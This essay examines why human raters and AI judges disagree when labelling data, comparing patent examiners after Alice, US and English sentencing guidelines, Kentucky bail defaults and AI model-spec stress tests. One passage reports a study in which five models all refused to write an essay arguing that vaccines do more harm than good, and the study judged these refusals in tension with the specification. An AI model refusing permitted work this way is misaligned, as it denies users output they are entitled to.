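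Chua and colleagues use the date of Malaysia's independence to illustrate the problem. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. If most raters choose 1957, then 1963 looks like a mistake. An answer that explained both dates would probably satisfy everyone, so part of the problem is that the raters had too few good answers to choose from.

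A reward model can preserve some support for the second-best answer, because it gives two answers equal rewards when raters split evenly between them. But raters may split evenly because they find both answers acceptable, or because half find the first offensive and half find the second offensive. A developer can tell these situations apart by asking raters whether each answer is acceptable as well as which is better.

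### One standard or a record of many views

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the usual names for the developer's choice, prescriptive and descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one written rule whether or not they agree with it, so a difference of opinion is an error. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, and the developer records the differences as useful data. Röttger and colleagues complained that most datasets of the time did neither properly, so the labels represented neither a clear policy nor the range of public opinion.

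They also ran a small experiment in which three groups of 20 people labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group gave their personal views, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. The second group followed detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The third group had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but received only a short definition, and they reached just 0.15. Telling people to apply a standard did not improve agreement when the standard had too little detail to apply. Equally detailed but bad guidelines might have produced as much agreement as the second group's, so the 0.78 does not show that those guidelines were right about hate speech.

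One argument for a single standard is accountability, because anyone can read a written rule and object to it, while a view spread across thousands of labels is hard to inspect. A single standard also makes quality control possible, because every disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule needs work. In descriptive data, a disagreement could equally be a mistake or a difference of opinion. A company that wants its model to treat harassment predictably also needs labels that express one policy, and such labels suit training methods that expect one correct label per case.

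The main argument for keeping the distribution of views is that any single standard reflects some group's views, and people outside the majority may have had no say in it. Once a majority vote has turned a 60–40 split into one label, later users of the data cannot distinguish it from a unanimous verdict. A developer who keeps the split can see which prompts are contested and adapt a model to different users. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted people's harm ratings significantly better when adapted in this way.

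Keeping the distribution is expensive, though. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, all from the population the developer wants to represent. Asking a model judge a hundred times can't replace them, because that measures variation in the model's output, not the range of human opinion. Not every difference between groups is worth keeping, either. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black raters were more likely to call African American English toxic. This is probably due more to unfamiliarity with the dialect than to a different idea of what is toxic.

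Most pipelines should use both approaches in turn. Descriptive ratings are most useful before there is a rule, because they show the developer what people disagree about. Once there is a rule, such as a safety policy, prescriptive ratings are better for training, and the earlier ratings still show who might object. Where no rule is needed, as with much of a reply's tone, the developer can keep the disagreement in the data.

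### A procedure for sorting disagreements

A developer can work out the cause of most disagreements in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Ask the same rater again.** Include the disputed cases among the repeats used to measure occasion noise. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Someone choosing at random between two answers will repeat the first choice half the time. If 10 of 100 choices change because raters were guessing, about 10 of the unchanged choices were probably guesses too. Repeat some undisputed cases as well, since raters who are guessing can agree by chance.

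2. **Ask for reasons.** Show raters who changed their minds both of their verdicts. Someone who misread the case will usually say so, while someone with no preference will have little to say for either verdict. Then question the raters who stood firm. Two people who understand "helpful" differently can each be perfectly consistent, so only their reasons will reveal the ambiguity. Sometimes the reasons reveal a disagreement about facts, as when the AI safety researchers in the *TASTE* study expected different results from the same technique, and evidence may settle it. People can also invent reasons afterward, so give more weight to a reason that the same rater applies across several cases.

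3. **Clarify the rule, then ask two questions.** Ask raters what the revised rule requires and, separately, whether they agree with it. If they still differ on the first question, the rule is still unclear. If they agree on the first and differ on the second, the disagreement is about values. Asking only the first question would make that disagreement disappear from the data without changing anyone's mind.

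4. **Decide what to do with the disagreements that remain.** If the model must behave in one way, the owner of the policy should choose and publish the reason. Otherwise, the developer can look for an answer that both sides accept, train on the split itself, or leave the case out. Keep the original verdicts in every case, because the next version of the policy may come down on the other side.

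## Clarifying an ambiguous rule for patent examiners and AI raters

When raters disagree because they read a rule differently, the obvious remedy is to rewrite the rule. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office tried this in 2019, after a Supreme Court decision had left examiners unsure which software inventions qualified for a patent. A year later, variation between examiners on this question had fallen 44% by the Office's measure. But examiners were also rejecting fewer applications, which could account for much or all of the drop. AI developers who rewrite rules so that model judges agree can run into the same problem, because agreement can rise when the judges simply find fewer violations.

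### How much depends on the examiner

A supervisor at the patent office assigns each new application to one of the eight to fifteen examiners who handle that technology. Frakes and Wasserman, drawing partly on interviews with former supervisors, describe the assignment as random in *Empirical Scholarship on the Prosecution Process at the PTO*. The examiner has an average of 19 hours to read the application, search for earlier inventions, write up any objections and answer the applicant's arguments.

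Frakes and Wasserman review several attempts to measure how much the choice of examiner matters. Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2003) studied 196 examiners connected with 182 litigated patents. The examiner's identity explained a notable part of the variance in features such as how often later patents cited the patents an examiner had handled. Lichtman (2004) compared about 2,200 applications with the resulting patents and concluded that differences between examiners explained about two-thirds of the variation in how heavily the wording changed. Both samples contained only granted patents, so neither study can show whether the grant itself depends on the examiner.

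Lemley and Sampat (2012) filled that gap by studying 10,000 applications filed in January 2001, including the unsuccessful ones. Examiners who had worked at the Office longer granted more applications. Frakes and Wasserman later used nearly 1.5 million applications to find out why. One reason was that examiners get less time per application as they are promoted. Those at GS-14, a senior pay grade, have roughly half as long as those at GS-7. An examiner who finds no grounds for rejection must grant the patent, so less time to search leads to more grants. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the grant rate would fall by 20% if all examiners had as much time as those at GS-7. Examiners who joined in the 1990s, when the Office's leaders encouraged granting, also kept higher grant rates for the rest of their careers.

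Rewriting a rule could reduce disagreement about what the rule means, but it would do little about disagreement caused by short deadlines or habits learned in training. In 2014, the Supreme Court left patent examiners with a rule that they could interpret in very different ways.

### The Alice decision and the Office's response

Alice Corporation held patents on a computerized method for making sure both sides of a financial trade pay. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the patents invalid because they covered an abstract idea carried out on an ordinary computer. Under the Court's test, an examiner first asks whether a claim (a sentence that defines what the patent would cover) is directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If it is, the examiner asks whether the claim adds an inventive concept. The Court did not define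 "abstract idea," so examiners had to compare each claim with those in earlier court decisions.

Toole and Pairolero (2020), economists at the Office, measured the effect in its study *Adjusting to Alice*. They compared 33 technology classes in which courts had heard disputes about abstract ideas with 382 classes in which courts had not. For each examiner, they calculated the share of first decision letters that rejected an application for ineligible subject matter. They used the variance of these shares within a technology to measure uncertainty. In the 18 months after *Alice*, these rejections rose by 31% in the affected technologies and the variance rose by 26%, relative to the others.

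The Office sent examiners preliminary instructions within days of the decision and updated them several times before issuing a memorandum in April 2018. Until then, an examiner could dismiss part of a claim as routine without citing any evidence. The memorandum required examiners to "make a factual determination" about whether that part was routine, according to the National Law Review. Toole and Pairolero found that the memorandum reduced the rejection rate in affected technologies by 1.6 percentage points relative to other technologies. The variance fell in both groups of technologies, so the memorandum had no distinct effect on variance.

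New guidance in January 2019 changed the steps of the analysis by splitting the question about abstract ideas in two:

1. **Does the claim contain an abstract idea?** The examiner checks it against three groups: mathematical concepts, certain methods of organizing human activity, and mental processes. If it fits none of them, it will normally pass.
2. **Does the claim put the idea to practical use?** If the rest of the claim limits the idea in a meaningful way, the claim is eligible and the examiner stops here.
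3. **Does the claim add an inventive concept?** The examiner reaches this question only if the answer to step 2 is no.

For example, a claim might cover a process that uses a well-known equation to calculate when rubber has cured and then opens the mold at that moment. A claim to the equation alone would not pass at step 2 because the equation is a mathematical concept, but this claim passes because it uses the equation to control a press.

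A year after the guidance, rejections in the affected technologies had fallen 25% and the variance had fallen 44%, again relative to other technologies. Andrei Iancu, then the USPTO's director, called the fall in uncertainty "remarkable" in the agency's press release.

### Did examiners agree more, or just reject less?

The variance of examiners' rejection rates would have fallen even if every examiner's rate had dropped by the same proportion. Suppose one examiner rejects 40% of applications and another rejects 20%. Each is 10 percentage points from their average, so the variance is 100. If both then reject a quarter fewer applications, their rates become 30% and 15%. Each is now 7.5 points from the average, so the variance is 56.25, which is 44% lower, although the stricter examiner is still twice as likely to reject an application. Toole and Pairolero reported a fall of the same size.

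The match is only approximate evidence, because the published figures subtract the changes in other technologies. Toole and Pairolero also adjusted for the number of applications per examiner and for chance variation in each examiner's rate, but not for the average rejection rate. The same arithmetic casts doubt on the effect of *Alice*. If every examiner had rejected 31% more applications, the variance would have risen by 72%. It rose by only 26%, so examiners' rejection rates were closer together, relative to the average, after the confusing decision than before.

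A different adjustment is more favorable to the guidance. It compares the variance of examiners' rejection rates with its maximum possible value, p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. The variance reaches this maximum only if every examiner rejects either everything or nothing. If the average rejection rate fell by a quarter from 30%, the maximum would fall by 17%, and the variance would still have fallen by about a third relative to it. The guidance may therefore have brought examiners closer together, but the 44% is a poor estimate of how much.

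Applicants did benefit in one respect. In the two-examiner example, getting the stricter examiner now raises the chance of rejection by 15 points, down from 20. But the Office could have achieved this by telling examiners to reject fewer applications, without clarifying anything. The guidance made the question more specific and also gave applicants a new way to pass, at step 2, so nobody can tell from these figures which change mattered more. To separate the two effects, the Office could have given the same applications to several examiners under the old and new instructions.

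### Agreement inside the Office and outside it

Examiners can also agree on an answer that courts reject. The guidance does not bind the courts, as Banner Witcoff's *U.S. Patent Office Report Shows Improving Post-Alice Patent Examination Outcomes* (2020) points out. In *In re Rudy* (2020), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that its own case law prevails wherever the guidance differs. A fall in rejections could therefore mean that examiners had stopped rejecting good applications, or that they had started granting patents that a court would strike down. Toole and Pairolero's data end with the examiners' first letters, so they do not show which happened.

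The Office's appeal board did not apply the guidance consistently at first. The law firm Knobbe Martens reviewed eight of the board's decisions from January 2019. Two treated the guidance as controlling and found the claims eligible, and a third reached the same result mainly on older authority. The other five found the claims ineligible, sometimes for reasons that seemed contrary to the guidance. In two cases decided within days of each other, the board held that collecting usage information was not an abstract idea but that collecting information was. These early decisions came in appeals that began before the guidance existed, so they may not be typical of later ones.

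The Office has kept revising its instructions. In August 2025 it reminded examiners in software-related fields that a step counts as a mental process only if a person could practically perform it in the mind. It also told them to reject a claim in a close case only if it was more likely than not ineligible. In September 2025 a panel that included the Office's director set aside the appeal board's rejection of a method for training a machine-learning model on new tasks without losing what it had already learned. The Office made that decision, *Ex parte Desjardins*, binding on the board in November. An instruction about close cases can reduce disagreement, since examiners who are unsure will now tend to decide the same way. It also increases the number of grants, so a later study of variance among examiners would again need to separate the two effects.

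### Finding unclear rules in AI specifications

AI developers can test a rule before anyone relies on it by having several models apply it to the same cases and checking where they disagree. Using only one model can hide an ambiguity, because its fluent answer may adopt one meaning without mentioning the others. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. The word can refer to decoration, maintenance or changes to the land, and the case depended on which meaning applied.

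In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's published specification, a long document describing how its models should behave. They gave the full specification to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had each model judge whether each of 5,000 replies from OpenAI models complied with it. The replies answered requests designed to bring two values into conflict, such as a request for a guaranteed cost saving, without caveats, to present to a company's board.

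Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies, with an average of 72%. Chance would produce 52% agreement, so kappa was 0.42. The judges would probably have agreed more often on ordinary requests.

Part of the disagreement was level noise, because Claude was stricter overall. It flagged 48% of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, while o3 flagged 36%. The two disagreed on 32% of the replies, so Claude alone flagged about 22% and o3 alone about 10%. If they had differed only in strictness, o3 would have flagged almost nothing that Claude passed. Adjusting for strictness would therefore leave much of the disagreement in place.

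The judges' reasons show what a clearer specification would need to settle. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The reply left out both topics and contained no false statements. Claude thought the omission violated the principle of factual accuracy, but o3 did not. Another reply gave a simplified example of how a bank might assess a loan. Claude accepted it as educational, while o3 considered it financial advice that needed a disclaimer. OpenAI could resolve the second dispute by adding a sentence on whether educational examples need disclaimers. Clearer wording alone cannot resolve the first, which requires a decision about how far a parent's wishes should shape a child's education.

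Other disagreements may have nothing to do with the rule's wording. *SpecEval* (2025) used model judges to score compliance with specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.0 Flash was consistently lenient and GPT-4.1 tended to be strict. Two judges' scores for the same model and specification could differ by more than 0.09. Rewriting a rule because of a gap like this would be a mistake if the judges rank the replies in the same order.

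Zhang and colleagues also looked for unclear rules without using judges, by comparing how twelve models answered the same requests. They argue that models trained on an ambiguous specification will behave differently from one another. For 1.1% of requests in a random sample, the replies of all five OpenAI models were flagged. This rose to 5.1% among requests where those five models disagreed strongly, so disagreement is useful for deciding which cases a person should read first. But in the other 95% of those cases at least one reply passed, so strong disagreement rarely meant that the specification ruled out every answer the models gave.

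Searching for disagreement among models also misses problems when all the models make the same choice. For example, all five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the refusals conflicted with the specification's principle that models should present any point on a spectrum of opinion, though a refusal might still be defensible under the principle of factual accuracy.

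### Rewriting rules automatically

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tried to both find and repair unclear rules. They took 56 rules from an earlier version of Claude's constitution and had five open models judge whether replies in real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Unanimity is a strict test, because five judges who each made independent errors 10% of the time would fail to reach it in 41% of cases. But the models split 94% of the time on the worst rule, that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality."

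That rule fits most conversations poorly. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, one judge may fail the reply because it never mentions equality, while another passes it because nothing in it denies equality. He and colleagues created some of this ambiguity when they turned a comparison into a requirement for a single reply. The original constitution asked a model to choose whichever of two replies better supported a principle. A judge comparing two spreadsheet answers can call them tied on equality, but a judge who has only one must decide whether not mentioning equality breaks the rule.

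One remedy was to keep the rule's wording and tell the AI judges how to interpret it. Luxi He and colleagues adapted twelve interpretive strategies from American legal practice, such as following the plain meaning of the words or considering the rule's purpose. They tested these on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for a yes-or-no verdict is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split scores 0.72.

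Average entropy fell from 0.59 to 0.40 when judges were asked to consider the purpose of a rule against making assumptions about the user. For a rule about preferring human control, the same instruction made almost no difference (0.64 and 0.66), but telling judges to treat any list in the rule as complete reduced entropy to 0.43. A developer would therefore have to choose a strategy for each rule, and the strategy that produces the most agreement may not be the one the rule's author intended.

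The other remedy was to have a small model rewrite the rule. He and colleagues applied twelve reading strategies to each draft, using a single model judge, and favored drafts on which the twelve verdicts agreed. Entropy fell sharply on 5,000 new conversations:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
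| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The revised rule on torture is easier to apply because a reply only has to avoid supporting torture, whereas under the original a reply about torture might have to condemn it. (The paper's discussion describes this change backwards.) Most conversations never mention torture, so almost every reply now passes. Entropy and the variance of examiners' rejection rates both fall when one verdict becomes rare, and the published averages do not show how much of the improvement came from this.

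A version of the method with no penalty for straying from the original text rewrote the rule on long-term risks to require "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme." Judges would rarely disagree about whether an answer contained a song, but the rewrite changed the rule's meaning. Seven people scored how well each rewrite preserved the original meaning, from −1 (changed significantly) to 1 (mostly preserved), and the song rule averaged −0.86. The revisions in the table came from a version that penalized large edits, and most of the seven thought each one preserved the original meaning.

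### A worked example

Suppose a developer requires replies to be "appropriately careful with medical questions." A user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure medicine. One reply explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, with some of these medicines, harm the kidneys, and it suggests asking a pharmacist first. Another reply only tells the user to see a doctor. One rater passes only the second reply because it gives no medical advice, while another passes only the first because it warns the user about the danger.

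The developer should begin by asking the owner of the rule what it is for. If the purpose is to keep people from harming themselves with medicines, a bare refusal does not serve it, since the user may take the ibuprofen anyway. The new instruction could be:

> Apply this rule when the user asks about starting, stopping, combining or changing the dose of a medicine. Otherwise, mark "does not apply." Pass the reply if it explains the main risk and tells the user when to ask a pharmacist or doctor. Fail it if it omits either or only refuses. Ignore any statement that the writer is not a doctor. If you don't know what the main risk is, mark "refer," and a pharmacist will decide.

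The opening sentence says when the rule applies, which prevents the problem with the equality rule. The sentence about doctors settles the kind of dispute that the model judges had over the loan example. Raters who lack the medical knowledge to decide can refer the case instead of guessing.

Before using the new instruction, the developer should have the rule's owner judge roughly 30 replies without seeing anyone else's verdicts. These should include several close cases but none of the replies that prompted the rewrite. People and at least two models from different companies can then judge the same replies, along with a larger random sample, under both the old and new instructions.

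Agreement alone is not enough to choose between the versions. A rewrite that makes failures rare can raise percentage agreement even if the raters never fail the same reply. The developer should also check whether the raters' verdicts now match the owner's more often.

If raters agree with each other more often but with the rule's owner less often, the rewrite has changed the rule's meaning. If several rewrites fail, the developer can drop the rule, much as American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague to follow.

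## Choosing how strictly a guideline binds

A clear rule can still give the wrong answer in an unusual case. Whoever writes it must decide whether raters have to follow it anyway, may set it aside if they explain why, or can treat it as advice. American federal courts have moved between these positions since 1987. The differences between judges' average sentences shrank somewhat after binding guidelines took effect. They grew again in the 2000s, but about half of that growth came before the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005.

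### The federal sentencing grid

The federal guidelines center on a table of 258 boxes, with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offense and six columns for the offender's criminal record. To find the row, a judge takes a base score for the crime and adjusts it for facts such as the amount of drugs or the use of a weapon. The box where the row and column meet gives a range of months in prison. As Anderson and colleagues explain, the top of the range is at most about 25% above the bottom. One box, for example, runs from 51 to 63 months.

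Under the binding guidelines, judges could leave the range on two grounds. The first was that the defendant had given substantial help in prosecuting someone else, but the judge could reward this only if the prosecutor asked. The second was that the case had an unusual feature the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered, which the judge had to explain on the record. The Commission expected departures for unusual features to be "rare." By the mid-1990s, judges were departing for substantial help in nearly 20% of cases and for unusual features in another 10–12%, so about three in ten sentences fell outside the guidelines even while they were binding.

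### Did binding guidelines bring judges together?

Anderson and colleagues studied 77,201 cases from 26 courthouses that appeared to assign cases at random. The gap in sentence length between two typical judges fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The average sentence rose from 29 months to 35 over the same period, so the gap shrank by about a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months.

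The timing makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to the guidelines. Most of it came between 1986–87 and 1988–89, but the guidelines covered only crimes committed after November 1, 1987. Anderson and colleagues estimate that judges sentenced about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 without the guidelines. They suspect that mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which Congress had passed a year before the guidelines took effect, contributed substantially. When they left out 1988 and compared the same judges in 1986–87 and 1989–90, the gap fell only from about 17% to 13%, a change that could be due to chance.

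The guidelines may also have had less effect on the time people spent in prison. Before 1987, parole officials used their own grid to decide when most prisoners were released, so two offenders with very different sentences for the same crime could have served similar terms. The reform abolished parole, so differences between judges' sentences became differences in time served.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's staff made a cleaner comparison of 1984–85 with 1994–95, when the guidelines were fully in force. They found that the share of the variance due to judges' overall severity fell from 2.32% to 1.24% in nine cities where the same judges served in both periods. In a larger sample of 41 cities, which included judges who served in only one period, it fell from 2.40% to 1.64%.

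These shares could have fallen even if judges stayed as far apart in months. In Anderson and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of sentences rose from 53 months in 1984–85 to 67 months in 1992–93, which makes the total variance 60% larger. If the variance grew as much in the Commission's 41 cities and the gap between judges stayed the same in months, the judges' share would have dropped from 2.40% to 1.50%, a larger fall than the staff reported. The gap would have shrunk relative to the average sentence, which had also grown, but which judge a defendant got would still have changed the sentence by as many months as before.

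Smaller studies had mixed results. Waldfogel found that the gap between judges grew in two of three districts. Payne found that it shrank for drug crimes in all three districts but for property crimes in only one. Anderson and colleagues object that few of the districts in the earlier research passed their tests for random assignment, and the same criticism applies to an early version of the Commission staff's study. Anderson and colleagues' own estimate is the best available. It suggests that level noise fell modestly and that the guidelines were probably one of several causes.

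The Commission's staff found that judges still differed more over particular kinds of crime (pattern noise) than in their overall severity. For robbery and immigration offenses, the judge's influence on the sentence increased.

The city also came to matter more, with its share of the variance in drug cases rising from 6.2% to 12.7%. Some of this increase may be legitimate, because courts do not assign cases to cities at random. Dealers in large distribution centers handle larger quantities, and Congress had tied drug sentences more closely to quantity in 1986. But the city's share would also have risen if each courthouse had developed its own way of using the guidelines.

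### How exceptions became the main source of variation

The narrow ranges worked as intended. The Commission calculated that the presumptive sentence, which comes from the box and any mandatory minimum, accounted for 75% of the variation in sentences in 2001. Judges' choices within the range accounted for just 0.07%. Departures for mitigating circumstances accounted for 2.2%, and departures for substantial assistance for 4.4%.

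Judges used these two departures about equally often, but the average reduction was 43 months for substantial help and 20 months for other mitigating circumstances. The Commission had written hundreds of pages on how to find the right box but very little on the reduction for substantial help, and there was no detailed national policy on how much help a defendant had to give or how large the reward should be. In 2002, three districts gave this reduction to more than 40% of offenders and another three gave it to fewer than 5%. Not all of this variation was noise, because defendants differ in how much help they give.

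Other exceptions went unrecorded. The lawyers could agree on a convenient fact, such as a smaller quantity of drugs, and the judge would then use a different box in the sentencing table. Researchers call this a "hidden departure" because the sentence appeared to follow the guidelines. In a survey from the mid-1990s, probation offices in 43% of the responding districts said that when plea agreements included guideline calculations, the facts behind them were accurate and complete at most half the time. Stricter limits on open departures could easily increase the hidden ones, as the Commission warned.

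### When the guidelines became advisory

Congress tightened the guidelines in April 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which required appeals courts to review departures afresh instead of deferring to the trial judge. Less than two years later, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory. Judges still had to calculate the range and consider it. The Court loosened the system again in December 2007. *Gall* required appeals courts to defer to trial judges even when a sentence fell outside the range, and *Kimbrough*, a crack cocaine case, let judges depart because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

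Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, followed judges through all four periods, using about 270,000 cases from courthouses that passed a test for random assignment. Yang measured the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, about one judge in six is at least that harsh. The last column of the table shows how much a judge one standard deviation more lenient than average raises the chance of a sentence below the guideline range.

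| Period | Status of the guidelines | Harsher judge, all prison sentences | Harsher judge, no mandatory minimum | Lenient judge, below-range sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2000–Apr. 2003 | Binding, deferential review | +2.6 months | +1.6 months | +4.8 points |
| May 2003–Jan. 2005 | Binding, strict review | +4.0 months | +3.2 months | +4.3 points |
| Jan. 2005–Nov. 2007 | Advisory | +4.7 months | +2.4 months | +5.4 points |
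| Dec. 2007–Sept. 2009 | Advisory, deferential review | +5.3 months | +3.3 months | +6.7 points |

The 2013 figures do not quite support Yang's conclusion in the journal version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), that disparities had "doubled since the Guidelines became advisory." The effect of a harsher judge doubled between the first period and the last, but half of the increase came in 2003 and 2004, when the guidelines bound judges most tightly. From then until 2009 the effect rose by about a third, and the margins of error overlap. For cases without a mandatory minimum, the effect looks almost the same in the last advisory period as in 2003 and 2004.

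The last column fits the usual story better. Judges differed least about going below the range when Congress had tightened the rules, and most after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. For below-range sentences that prosecutors had not requested, the figure rose from 4.3 points in the first period to 7.4 in the last. Advisory guidelines probably led judges to differ more about when to make an exception. Their effect on sentence length is much less certain, and nobody has explained why the gap in length grew under the PROTECT Act.

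In *Federal Sentencing Disparity*, a 2015 working paper for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, Rhodes, Kling and colleagues used data from after *Booker* to measure how widely sentences were spread around the average for each box of the grid. Between 2005 and 2012, the spread grew in all eight groups of offenders without weapons or sex offenses. Among offenders with weapons offenses it did not grow, and in one group it shrank. Rhodes and colleagues do not claim that *Booker* caused these trends, since they had no earlier data for comparison. A wider spread could also mean either that judges were disagreeing more or that they were all paying more attention to relevant facts that the grid leaves out.

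Rhodes and colleagues could not reproduce Yang's finding that judges appointed after *Booker* were less anchored to the guidelines than judges who had worked under the binding version. Yang's finding would suggest that experience with a strict rule creates a habit that lasts after the rule is relaxed. With more years of data, however, Rhodes and colleagues found that the judges appointed earlier were more likely to give disparate sentences.

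In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of judges said the advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the earlier mandatory version.

### Wide ranges in England and Wales

English courts follow a fixed series of steps but can then choose from a much wider range of sentences than federal courts can. Roberts and Pina-Sánchez, in *From Principles to Populism*, use street robbery as an example. The court first rates the harm and the offender's culpability, each on three levels. Medium harm and low culpability give a starting point of two years and a range of one to four years. The court then moves up or down for aggravating and mitigating factors, and later steps cover matters such as a guilty plea. The top of this range is four times the bottom, compared with at most about 1.25 times in a federal box.

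By law, English courts must "follow" the guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice, but this only requires them to stay within the range for the whole offense, not the narrower range for each category. For one category of assault causing actual bodily harm, the guideline's range runs from a community order to 51 weeks in custody, but the court may impose anything from a fine to three years in custody without having to invoke the interests of justice.

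The measured gains in consistency have been small. *A Review of Consistency in Sentencing* (Poppleton, Wedlock and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that the Sentencing Council commissioned of three of its own guidelines. The researchers tested how often they could predict a case's outcome from the legally relevant facts. For domestic burglary, the figure rose from 77% before the guideline to 78% afterward. It stayed at 62% for drug supply and 43% for shoplifting. Unexplained differences between courts fell by 22% for drug supply but did not fall for the other two offenses.

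Results for assault were more encouraging. Pina-Sanchez and Linacre (2014), in *Enhancing Consistency in Sentencing*, found that after a new guideline took effect in 2011, legal factors explained more of the variation in sentences and similar assaults received more similar sentences. But the unexplained variation fell steadily through the year, and Pina-Sanchez and Linacre say they cannot conclusively credit the guideline.

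Wide ranges may still work despite these figures. England had issued its first formal guidelines in 2004, so these studies mostly compare a new guideline with older guidance, whereas the American studies compare a strict grid with almost no rules. The English data also lacked some important facts about harm and culpability. And the three-guideline study compared courts, although another study that Poppleton and colleagues discuss, based on more than 7,000 transcripts of sentencing remarks, found that most of the disparity was between judges. Comparing courts can miss disagreement between judges in the same court.

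The English research is more useful for showing which parts of a guideline courts apply inconsistently. Of 34 burglary factors, 30 had about the same effect on sentences from court to court. The four exceptions were intoxication, remorse, efforts to address one's behavior, and previous convictions. With remorse, a court must decide how sincere it is and how much it should affect the sentence. The result for previous convictions may be an artifact, since the data recorded only whether an offender had any, not how many or how serious they were. A developer could keep firm rules for most of a guideline and look for the few factors that need more explanation.

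Asking raters whether a guideline works is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. In a 2021 survey, almost 90% of English judges and magistrates said that consistency had improved, but the data support a much weaker conclusion.

### Recommendations in Kentucky

Advice can change decisions even when it contains no new information. Kentucky judges who set bail already received a computer-generated score for each defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores, though judges remained free to require it.

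Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. The effect was similar for defendants just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant committed a violent crime, the recommendation would reduce the blame on a judge who had followed it and increase the blame on one who had ignored it.

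Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the default recommendation, which widened the gap in lenient decisions between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Megan Stevenson, who studied the same reform in 2018, found that judges gradually returned to their previous habits. A developer who tests a new default for only a month could therefore overestimate how much it will change raters' behavior.

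People may also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that when a calculation error made the sentence recommended by the guidelines too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed. A mistake in an advisory rule can therefore spread through many decisions, and raters' freedom to ignore the rule only partly protects against this.

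### Three designs for AI raters

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from revealing where private individuals live. The strictest rule would fail any reply that contains a private person's home address, with no exceptions. Raters will agree almost perfectly when they apply it, but it would also fail every useful reply to a user who types out a friend's address and asks the model to format it as a shipping label.

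At the other extreme, the developer could tell raters to pass replies that show proper respect for privacy. The raters would all pass the shipping label, but they would probably disagree about a retired politician's address, or about a reply that describes a teacher's house well enough for a stranger to find it without giving the address.

A default with recorded overrides falls between these two designs. The rater applies the address rule, records the result, and may then give a different verdict with a reason. The federal guidelines treated unusual cases similarly. This design takes longer than either of the others, but it lets the developer see where the rule fails.

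The leading AI companies mix these approaches in the documents that govern their models. In OpenAI's Model Spec, which Zhang and colleagues tested, each instruction has a level that sets who can override it. Nobody who uses the model can override the root-level rules, which include a ban on sexual content involving minors. Many other instructions are defaults, some of which a developer or user can change by asking. Hints in the context can override the lowest-level instructions, which cover matters such as style.

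Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to relying on rules, because rules cannot anticipate every situation. Claude's Constitution, by Askell and colleagues, acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue around. It keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for cases where the potential harm is so severe that Anthropic would rather accept an occasional bad result than risk a wrong exception.

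The two companies therefore agree about the extremes and differ mainly in how they handle the many cases in between. Two raters can check the conversation to see whether a user asked for blunt feedback, but they may well disagree about whether the situation called for it. Defaults that yield to instructions should therefore produce less disagreement than defaults that yield to a rater's sense of what is best, but they will also miss more of the cases in which a sensible person would have made an exception without being asked.

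Both documents describe how a model should behave, but a developer does not have to give raters the same freedom as the model. A company could train a model to use judgment about privacy while giving its raters a much firmer rule for common cases. The labels would be more consistent, but if the raters were never shown the exceptions, the model would learn to ignore them too.

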